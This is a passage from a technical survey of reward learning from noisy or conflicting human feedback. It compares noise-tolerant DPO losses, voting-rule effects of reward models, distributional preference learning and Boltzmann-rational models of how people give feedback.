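| Logistic | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
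| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Flip rate in the human model | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

The sigmoid loss is also redescending. At γ = 2 the Hölder-DPO loss is symmetric, since ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = −1 at every margin, so the argument about uniform flips applies to it too. The two losses come from different theories but work in much the same way, by concentrating training on pairs the model is unsure how to rank.

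Fujisawa and colleagues also use their loss to estimate e, the share of labels that are wrong. If the loss ignores flipped labels, it fits only the clean share of the data, 1 − e. They add a scaling factor to the model, and its best-fitting value estimates 1 − e, which gives an estimate of e. They then flag that share of the data, starting with the labels to which the trained model gives the lowest probability. The method assumes that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. That is reasonable for clear pairs, but at a true margin of 1 a flipped label still has a probability of 27%.

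On the film-review task, with 40% of labels flipped, the default setting estimated a flip rate of 24%, and 93% of the labels it flagged really were flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged labels were then really flipped. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

Detection of flipped labels was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a cleaned-up dataset of 42,500 comparisons with flips added, but GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, so the model may have spotted flips by recognising GPT-4's style. A harder test used OASST1, a set of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, Hölder-DPO's answers won 63.1% of the comparisons, ordinary DPO's 58.0% and robust DPO's 57.4%. With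 12 billion parameters, the figures were 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%.

The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, before any were deliberately flipped. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged pairs, they often found that both answers helped with a harmful request. An annotator who has to pick one of two unacceptable answers hasn't necessarily made an error, so part of the 25% is probably comparisons with no good answer. The model can also assign low probability to labels from people with minority views, and the method would remove those labels as noise.

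### Guarding against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't assume a particular kind of noise. The developer defines a set of datasets close to the recorded one, and training minimises the loss on the worst of them. Dr. DPO, a method from 2024, takes its name from this approach. As Fujisawa and colleagues give it, the loss is

−b log of the average of σ(z)^(1/b),

where b is a positive setting and the average runs over all pairs. A worst-case loss should give the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss, but this formula gives them the least. With b = 1, a pair at a margin of −2 has about a seventh of the weight of a pair at 2. Minimising the formula is then the same as maximising the average of σ(z), which is also what the sigmoid loss does. So at that setting Dr. DPO tolerates uniform flips because it is a symmetric loss in another form, and has little to do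 with the worst case. Fujisawa and colleagues class it as not redescending, but by this formula the push from an extreme outlier does shrink to zero.

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose a loss designed for the worst case. They argue that earlier versions are too cautious, because the worst-case dataset can be full of prompts and answers that almost never occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and answers as they are and treats only the preferences as uncertain. If q is the estimated probability that people prefer answer A, DPO-PRO trains on whichever probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q fits the model worst, where ρ sets the degree of caution.

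Suppose ρ is 0.1 and q is 0.8. Once the model favours A, the worst-case probability for A is 0.67, so training stops widening the margin at 0.72, whereas the ordinary soft label would take it to 1.39. If q is 0.6, the range includes values below one half and the best margin is zero. The method therefore discards weak preferences, including real ones. With a single vote, q is 0 or 1 and the range has no width, so the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

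*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tests DPO-PRO by training models on UltraFeedback and having an AI judge compare their answers. With 30% of the preferences flipped, DPO-PRO did slightly worse than the baselines. With 60% flipped, it beat both ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO at every level of caution tested. At that rate, though, most labels favour the worse answer, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. The result supports caution when the feedback is mostly misleading, but it doesn't show that DPO-PRO can recover what people prefer.

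### Comparisons from 2026

Two recent studies compare some of these losses with newer methods that estimate whether each pair's label is wrong. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They then used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means that the flipped labels did no net damage.

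| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, true rate given | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, true rate given | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered some of the lost performance here, unlike in the tests by Nishimori and colleagues. Label smoothing made performance worse. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO reduce or reverse the effect of labels that contradict the trained model. They scored 53.8% and 52.8% with no flips added, so again some of their advantage doesn't depend on the added noise.

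In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compare that method with ROPO and Dr. DPO, measuring each one's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same data. Over the 21 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark that used unmodified UltraFeedback, ROPO averaged 59.6% and PLC-DPO 60.7%. Over all 57 combinations, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, Dr. DPO 50.3% and ROPO 46.7%, and ROPO's worst result was 12.7%. The paper used one fixed setting for each method, so retuning might have improved ROPO's results. Still, a developer who chose ROPO for its results on one dataset could have ended up with a much worse model than ordinary DPO would have produced on another.

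When 30% of its training labels were flipped, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels 61.9% of the time using PLC-DPO, 56.9% using ROPO and 33.8% using Dr. DPO. The test used only the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. Neither comparison includes SymPO or Hölder-DPO, so it is unclear how they would do against the pair-by-pair methods.

### What tolerance costs

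Symmetric losses can keep the order of preferences and lose their strength. If a share s of reviewers pick A, the average symmetric loss on the pair is

(2s − 1) ℓ(z) + (1 − s) K.

For any s above one half, this is lowest where ℓ is lowest. With the sigmoid loss, that happens at an infinite margin, whether 55% of reviewers prefer A or 95% do. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses can't recover the exact size of rewards. Soft labels that record stated confidence have the same problem, because an 80% label gives the pair 0.6 times the weight that a 100% label would but doesn't change the best margin.

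The strength of a preference matters because it determines how far RLHF should move the model from its starting point. With a penalty weight of 1, a preference that 95% of people share should multiply the odds of answer A over B by 19, and one that 55% share should multiply them by only 1.2. If training loses this difference, the model may favor one answer as strongly in near-ties as in clear cases. Some information about strength survives, because training usually stops well before margins become infinite and one-sided pairs get larger updates along the way. The language-model experiments measured only win rates, so they don't show how much survives.

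Tolerating wrong labels also conflicts with convexity. A convex loss curves only upwards, so training a linear model with one can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In 2010, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio studied a broad class of convex losses that approach zero as the margin grows, including the logistic loss. They proved that for any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, there is a small dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly, but on which training with labels flipped at that rate produces a rule no better than guessing.

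A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. If ℓ(z) is convex, then K − ℓ(−z) is concave, and symmetry makes the two equal, so ℓ must be both convex and concave. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is one such line. Long and Servedio's result does not apply to it because it has no lower bound, so the developer has to limit the size of the parameters by other means. Robust DPO's loss is also convex, and the result does not apply to it for the same reason.

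The unhinged loss is only a partial solution because it gives every label a weight of 1, however well the model already fits it. With a linear reward model, training then amounts to averaging the differences between preferred and rejected answers, and the model can't concentrate on the pairs it gets wrong. On the digits with no flips added, the unhinged loss was 12 percentage points less accurate than the logistic loss, and it was clearly better only at flip rates of 30% and above. The non-convex sigmoid and ramp losses did better than the unhinged loss at every noise level. For reward models built on neural networks, giving up convexity seems less harmful than weighting every label equally, since training a neural network isn't a convex problem anyway.

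A loss that ignores outliers also ignores some correct labels, since a correct label can contradict the model when the model is wrong. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour long summaries and scores a padded one 5 points above a short one. If a careful reviewer prefers the short one, that label would push the model with a strength of 0.99 under the logistic loss and 0.0003 under Hölder-DPO. DPO starts with all margins at zero, so no label is an outlier at first, but whatever the model learns early becomes harder to correct. An experiment with PLC-DPO illustrates the danger of judging labels too soon. The full method trains with ordinary DPO before it starts correcting labels, and then corrects only where its confidence is high. It averaged 59.0% against ordinary DPO on four benchmarks, but 48.9% without those two precautions.

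Part of this waste is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues consider a learner that knows a pair's true margin z and has one label for it, which is as likely to be flipped as not. Even the best rule for deciding whether the label is flipped errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|z|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of 20,000 pairs would require margins of about 10 on all of them, so that almost nobody honestly chose the other answer. In their language-model runs, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the clean ones, and at most half of its flags were right.

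Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to remove suspicious pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained with ordinary DPO on the rest. This worked better than training with Hölder-DPO on the full dataset, which suggests that the tolerant loss kept the model from learning as much as it could from the clean labels. They didn't measure how many correct labels they had removed.

All of these losses do poorly when errors follow a pattern. In Luo and colleagues' second simulation, flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true reward. The learned weights were off by 0.591 radians with ordinary DPO, 0.592 with robust DPO and 0.566 with RW-DPO, the best method tested. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, the error was 0.153 radians. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, but this helps only if its model of the errors is right. When reviewers'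 judgment is consistently biased, changing the loss can do little, and the learner needs a better model of the reviewers.

The last table compares the losses on the criteria discussed here. The second column shows whether a developer must supply a noise setting, and the third shows whether uniform flips can change which reward model has the lowest expected loss.

| Loss | Noise setting needed | Flips can change the winner | Strength of preference | Push from an extreme outlier | Convex |
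|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | No | Yes | Learned, but too small | Full | Yes |
| Robust DPO | Flip rate | No, if the rate is right | Learned, if the rate is right | Stronger than logistic | Yes, with no lower bound |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | No | No | Lost | Near zero | No |
| Unhinged | No | No | Lost | Same as any other label | Yes, with no lower bound |
| ROPO's loss | Mix of two losses | Yes | Partly learned | Reduced | Depends on the mix |
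| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | No | No | Lost | Near zero | No |
| Dr. DPO, b = 1 | No | No | Lost | Near zero | No |
| DPO-PRO | Degree of caution | Yes | Understated on purpose | Full | Yes |

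## Feedback from people who disagree

The loss functions above assume that each pair of answers has one right label. When two reviewers want different things, both labels are right, but an ordinary reward model still has to give each answer a single score.

Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer answer B to answer A by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer A by 5 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, B wins 60% of the comparisons, and the logistic loss is lowest when B scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than A. But A is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. If the 40% had preferred A by only 1 unit, B would be better on average by 0.2 units, but the labels would be the same, so a model trained only on the labels can't distinguish the two cases.

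*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the reviewer is or which instructions she followed. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly.

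They prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The comparisons do give the right order if hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every answer, as ordinary inattention might. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the value of one answer varies far more between students than the value of the other.

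### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With two answers this is the same as a majority vote, but with three or more it can rank one answer above another that most people prefer.

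Suppose 55% of reviewers prefer short summaries and 45% prefer detailed ones. They compare a short summary, a detailed one, and a clumsier rewrite of the detailed one that everyone likes slightly less than the original.

| Summary | Preferred to short | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to rewrite | Average | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Detailed | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
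| Rewrite | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The detailed summary gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the short one. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people would choose the detailed summary over the short one, but only 45% do.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model with the lowest loss ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average recorded win rate. At the lowest loss, the upward and downward pushes on each answer's reward cancel out, so its average predicted win rate equals its average recorded win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the order by reward must match the order by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise,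 so they match the Borda order only roughly.

Without the rewrite, the short summary would have won with 55%. The rewrite adds no information about what people want from a summary, yet it changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. The learned rewards can therefore depend on how often each kind of answer was sampled.

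Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many reduce each pair of answers to its majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under Copeland, the short summary comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents loss functions designed to match particular voting rules.

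Borda also rewards dishonest voting. If the reviewers who like short summaries all claimed to prefer the rewrite to the original, the detailed summary's average would fall to 45% and the short one would win.

Supporters of Borda argue that it favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, though critics reply that this makes for bland answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rule in effect replaces how much a person benefits from an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers, which reduces the influence of extreme preferences. This hurts the students who badly need the grant information. It also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

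### Recovering how much people care

The 60–40 example assumed that reviewers always pick the answer they prefer. If they instead choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, they make fewer errors when their preference is stronger, so their choices give some information about strength. The 60% who slightly prefer B (by 1 unit) pick it 73% of the time, and the 40% who strongly prefer A (by 5 units) pick it 99% of the time, so A wins 56% of the comparisons. But the answer that is better on average doesn't always win most comparisons. If the majority preferred B by 3 units, A would still be better on average, by 0.2 units, but would win only 43% of the comparisons.

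Asking the same person several times can fill this gap. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that the ranking has to detect. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method estimates each person's preference strength within known limits and averages the estimates. It needs about four times as many repeats each time Δ is halved, because cutting off estimates at the limits biases them.

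The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent and that people's choices become more reliable at a known rate as their preferences get stronger. A reviewer who remembers her last answer will repeat it, and the repeated answer gives no information about how much she cares. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

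*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the strength of people's preferences from how long they take to choose, using a psychological model in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. This works with anonymous reviewers and needs no repeats, but people can also choose slowly because the answers are long.

### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), learns a probability distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that someone prefers A is

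P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A 60% win rate fits means 0.25 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, but also means 2.5 apart with a combined standard deviation of 10. The model has to use comparisons with other answers to tell these apart. A second version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards.

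The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The models' training data didn't show which half a pair came from. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one, on prompts written to trick a chatbot into causing harm. In the "cautious" rows, each answer's score is the 1st percentile of its reward distribution, so an answer scores well only if nearly all of its possible rewards are high.

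| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

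Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model until the researchers added caution. But DPL did detect the mixture of labels. In the bell-curve version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% with only harmlessness labels, but 53% with both. This was an early result, and the researchers tested reward models on prepared answers without training a chatbot. The conflict was also between two sets of instructions, a cleaner split than most disagreements between people.

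Zhang and colleagues later tested the bell-curve version of DPL on MultiPref, where four people label each pair. They measured how well a model's outputs distinguished pairs the annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DPL scored 0.549 and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model 0.458. However, DPL predicted individual preferences correctly only 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary model.

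Their own version also learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, and it accounts for people judging similar answers alike. It raised the separation score to 0.615, with an accuracy of 66.4%. Detection is still weak, but it no longer lowers accuracy.

Labels can vary because people disagree about an answer or because the answer is hard to assess. A wide distribution doesn't show which, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random errors of judgment as hidden context.

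### Training on how annotators split

With many labels for each item, a developer can train directly on the shares. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, had a 7-billion-parameter language model state a probability for each possible label and rewarded it for matching the annotators:

reward = H × (1 − D).

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities for the labels and the shares of annotators who chose each label. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. H is the normalised entropy of the annotators' labels, which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. H is meant to give disputed items more influence.

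The main test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Training | Distance from annotators | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Annotators' shares, without H | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Annotators' shares, with H | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels made the model worse at representing the annotators than no training. On this task, training on the share of annotators who chose each label, which keeps the minority labels, made the model better at both representing the annotators and predicting the majority label.

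The role of H is doubtful. The training method, GRPO, samples several outputs for each item, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. H is the same for every output on an item, so it cancels almost completely, except that unanimous items have a reward of zero and drop out. The extra gain with H may be mostly chance, since each result comes from a single run. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, the distance was 0.465 with H and 0.449 without it.

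A model can also match the amount of disagreement among annotators but be wrong about which answers they chose. In an example that Wu and colleagues present as a success, 45% of annotators said that the second sentence followed from the first, 38% said it contradicted the first, and 17% said neither. The trained model gave "neither" a probability of 50%. This still improved on the untrained model, which was certain that the sentences contradicted each other.

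*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared label smoothing, which softens every label equally, with soft labels based on the share of annotators who chose each label. The soft labels came closer to the annotators, with a divergence of 0.356 against 0.473 for label smoothing. The benefit therefore comes partly from knowing which items people dispute, not just from making the model less confident.

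Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one reward function for everyone and learn how reliably different kinds of people follow it:

P(A preferred) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))),

where k depends on facts about the annotator, such as education. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards, and propose choosing the answer with the highest lower bound. These intervals measure uncertainty from limited data, so they shrink as labels accumulate, whereas the width of a DPL distribution need not.

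Liu and colleagues interpret an annotator with a negative k as non-expert or even adversarial. But in the 60–40 example, with Bradley–Terry choices, two solutions fit equally well: either B is better by 1, with k = 1 for the majority and −5 for the minority, or A is better by 5, with k = 1 for the minority and −0.2 for the majority. To get a unique answer, the developer must fix part of the formula for k in advance, and in this example that choice determines which group counts as irrational.

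### Noise, signal or something to preserve

Researchers disagree about how to treat variation in labels. The traditional view in language processing is that each item has a correct label and that disagreement is noise to remove with clearer guidelines or a majority vote. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defends this view for some tasks. It recommends fixing mistakes caused by inattentive annotators or unclear guidelines. When a task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience, it treats their disagreement as a signal that developers should record and analyse.

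Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating disagreement as a signal doesn't go far enough. They use Plank's term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, as distinct from errors such as a wrong click, and call preserving it a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. If variation is only a signal, developers have no reason to keep it when it doesn't improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues think a preference dataset should represent people's differing values even then. They recommend recruiting annotators who reflect the target population and publishing each person's labels.

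One objection is that a system often has to choose a single action. Xu and colleagues answer with the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. The record keeps the minority's reasons available for later decisions, though it doesn't settle how much weight those reasons should have in the present one.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that the system's behaviour should reflect each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size. In the 60–40 example, the system would give answer A 40% of the time. This would raise the average benefit by 0.56 over always giving B, compared with 1.4 for always giving A.

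The results from SHALA-LLM support modelling variation in labels as a signal, at least where many people label each item. They can't show that variation is worth preserving for its own sake, because that depends on whom a system should serve. Anyone who wants to preserve it still needs a way to exclude errors, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably.

### Telling a minority from noise

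Suppose 10% of students always prefer the answer that mentions grants, and 90% prefer the one that doesn't. Under the logistic loss, training stops when the model scores the answer without grants higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Each minority label then has a gradient nine times as large as each majority label, so the two groups' gradients cancel, and the model still predicts that 10% of students will prefer the answer that mentions grants.

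Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels remove this balance. The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO at its default setting keep widening the margin in the majority's favour, because each minority label has no more influence than a majority label. Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 10% corrects the 90% majority to 100%. These methods work as intended if the 10% of labels are mistakes, but if they come from students who need the grants, the methods discard those students' preferences.

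Methods designed to protect minority preferences can also discount them. *FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, combines several annotators' grades into a soft label for DPO, and they say it preserves minority preferences better than other methods. But an early step finds a consensus by giving zero weight to annotators whose distance from it is large relative to the typical deviation. If more than half of the annotators choose the same grade, the typical deviation is zero, so the published formula gives everyone else zero weight. A later step brings all the annotators back but orders them by how close they are to that consensus, so the dissenters' influence depends on the settings.

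Their test for disputed pairs gives the best score to a model that predicts a 50% chance that each answer is preferred. Such a model favors neither answer, but it doesn't represent a group that consistently wants one of them.

Tests of robustness can also treat disagreement as noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates structured noise by flipping labels so that shorter answers tend to win, and counts a method as successful when it resists the change. But reviewers who like short answers would produce much the same pattern, and Zhang and colleagues traced 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref, and 44% in HelpSteer2, partly to length.

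Researchers can distinguish some of these cases if they record who gave each label. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each judge three similar pairs, and 10% of all the labels go against the majority. If every reviewer independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, about one of them will dissent on all three pairs. If a tenth of the reviewers hold a different view, about 100 will. The pooled labels are the same in both cases, so researchers need reviewer identities to tell them apart.

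*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts ambiguous instructions and annotators' fixed biases among the causes of stable disagreement, so an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others may still have misread the task.

Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish genuine variation from error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a procedure in which annotators explain their labels and each explanation is then judged for validity in a second round. An unusual label counts as variation if its explanation is valid and as an error if not. Xu and colleagues consider such explanations useful but not enough to solve the problem. Participants in Wu's experiment sometimes justified answers they had actually rejected, which is another reason for caution.

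Building a separate model of each annotator doesn't guarantee that minorities are represented either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms, most of them designed to predict individual annotators' ratings, on 46 datasets. The algorithms were less accurate for people who disagreed more with others. On a 100-point scale, the average squared error rose by about 250 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of items a person had rated made no significant difference.

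Some of those dissenters may be unpredictable because they are careless, while others may hold consistent views that the algorithms fail to learn. The study doesn't separate the two groups. Having each person rate the same items again would help, because we can't expect a model to predict a dissenter's answers better than her own earlier answers do.

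## Models of how people produce feedback

Every method described so far relies on a model of how people produce feedback, even if it is only the assumption that people usually pick the answer they prefer. Comparing reviewers can show that one of them is careless or unusual, but to correct a bias they all share, the learner needs a model that includes that bias.

### From behaviour to belief

A human model gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible reward function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function r in light of the feedback:

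P(r | feedback) = P(feedback | r) × P(r) / P(feedback).

P(r) is the prior. P(feedback) is the same for every r, so the evidence favours whichever reward functions made the feedback more probable.

The most common human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of a choice grows exponentially with its reward:

P(she picks c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options she could have picked. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

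Suppose the reviewer chooses between a short summary and a detailed one. She values either brevity or detail, and the matching summary is worth 1 unit more to her than the other. The system starts out 90% sure that she values brevity, and then she picks the detailed summary.

| β | Chance of this choice if she values brevity | Chance if she values detail | New probability that she values detail |
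|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 15% |

One click overturns the prior at high rationality, but at low rationality she would have to pick the detailed summary five times in a row before the system's probability that she values detail rose above 50%. If β were infinite, a single mistaken choice would permanently rule out the true reward function.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the exponential form of the Boltzmann model. If all we know about someone is how far her choices fall short of the best option on average, the model is the most random pattern of choices that fits that knowledge, so it adds no further assumptions. This argument makes the model a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

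### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to feedback that doesn't look like a choice. The learner needs to know which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for. It needs to know the behaviours because a reward function can score them but can't score a sentence or a button press.

| Feedback | What the person could choose from | What her choice stands for |
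|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two behaviours she saw | The one she picked |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have shown | The one she showed |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow her push |
| Stop | Switching the robot off or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the full planned path |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

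Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. The trip is worth −2 to the owner overall if the rug matters to her and 1 if it doesn't. Standing still is worth 0. With β = 1, she has an 88% chance of switching the robot off in the first case and a 27% chance in the second, so a stop is 3.3 times as likely if the rug matters. The robot can use this evidence to avoid rugs in other rooms.

Doing nothing is also evidence. If she watches the robot cross the rug and doesn't stop it, that is about 6:1 evidence that the rug doesn't matter. If she was in another room, she couldn't have stopped the robot, so a learner that assumes she was watching will draw a strong conclusion without any evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk, since nobody observes the options a person had in mind and the learner can get them wrong.

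When someone gives several kinds of feedback, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual pieces, assuming that each depends only on the reward function. The learner can also choose what to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for refining the reward estimate. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path probably thought that a correction wouldn't be enough.

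A hand-written reward function fits the formula too. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats it as one choice among all the reward functions its author could have written. As Jeon and colleagues describe the method, the author is more likely to write a function w if it produces good behaviour in the settings where she tests it:

P(she writes w | r) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w produces in testing).

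Suppose an engineer writes a function that rewards short summaries and tests it only on news articles. She may want short summaries of everything, or she may want detailed summaries of contracts but not have considered contracts when she wrote the function. She would have written the same function in both cases, so it is no evidence of what she wants for contracts. A system that was 70% sure she wanted short summaries of contracts should remain 70% sure, whereas one that took the function literally would be certain. The remaining doubt gives the first system a reason to ask her, or to be cautious, when a contract arrives.

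### Learning from several kinds of feedback at once

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, using a separate human model for each. The system uses the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and the ordinal regression described earlier for ratings. For demonstrations, it applies the Boltzmann formula to each step, scoring an action by the total reward it leads to if the person acts as well as possible afterwards.

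The model of stops differs from the one that Jeon and colleagues use. A supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes add up:

P(she stops it now) = 1 − exp(−λ × reward lost so far),

where λ measures how strict she is and older mistakes can count for less. With λ = 0.5, she intervenes with a probability of 39% once the agent has lost 1 unit and 78% once it has lost 3.

A neural network estimates the reward of each action in each situation, together with its uncertainty. Training adjusts these estimates to make all the feedback probable while keeping them close to the prior. Because every kind of feedback enters as a probability, developers don't directly choose how much weight a demonstration should have against a comparison. Instead, they set or estimate β and λ, which describe how reliable people are and largely determine the weights.

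The researchers tested the system on three small grid worlds and three control tasks, such as balancing a pole. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. Learning from all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best score on four of the six tasks. In a grid world with a cliff, the combined approach scored 100, whereas averaging separately trained reward models scored 54.9. Demonstrations alone did best at landing a spacecraft. When the researchers held the total amount of feedback fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, so part of the advantage came from having more feedback.

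They also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time while the learner still assumed it was as reliable as before. In two grid worlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its score when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupt. Systems that relied on only one of those kinds kept between 22% and 79%. But corrupt demonstrations cut the combined system's score to between 38% and 50% of its original level.

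All of this feedback was simulated, and the corruption consisted of extra noise or wrong settings for people's reliability. Real people often make related errors across different types of feedback. A reviewer who overrates long summaries will probably favor them in both comparisons and ratings, and write long ones when asked for a demonstration. Combining the three would then make the learner more confident that longer summaries are better.

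### People who lack knowledge or are still learning

Annotators can also make mistakes because they don't know enough to judge an answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well an annotator's choices are likely to match her real preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, reward models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

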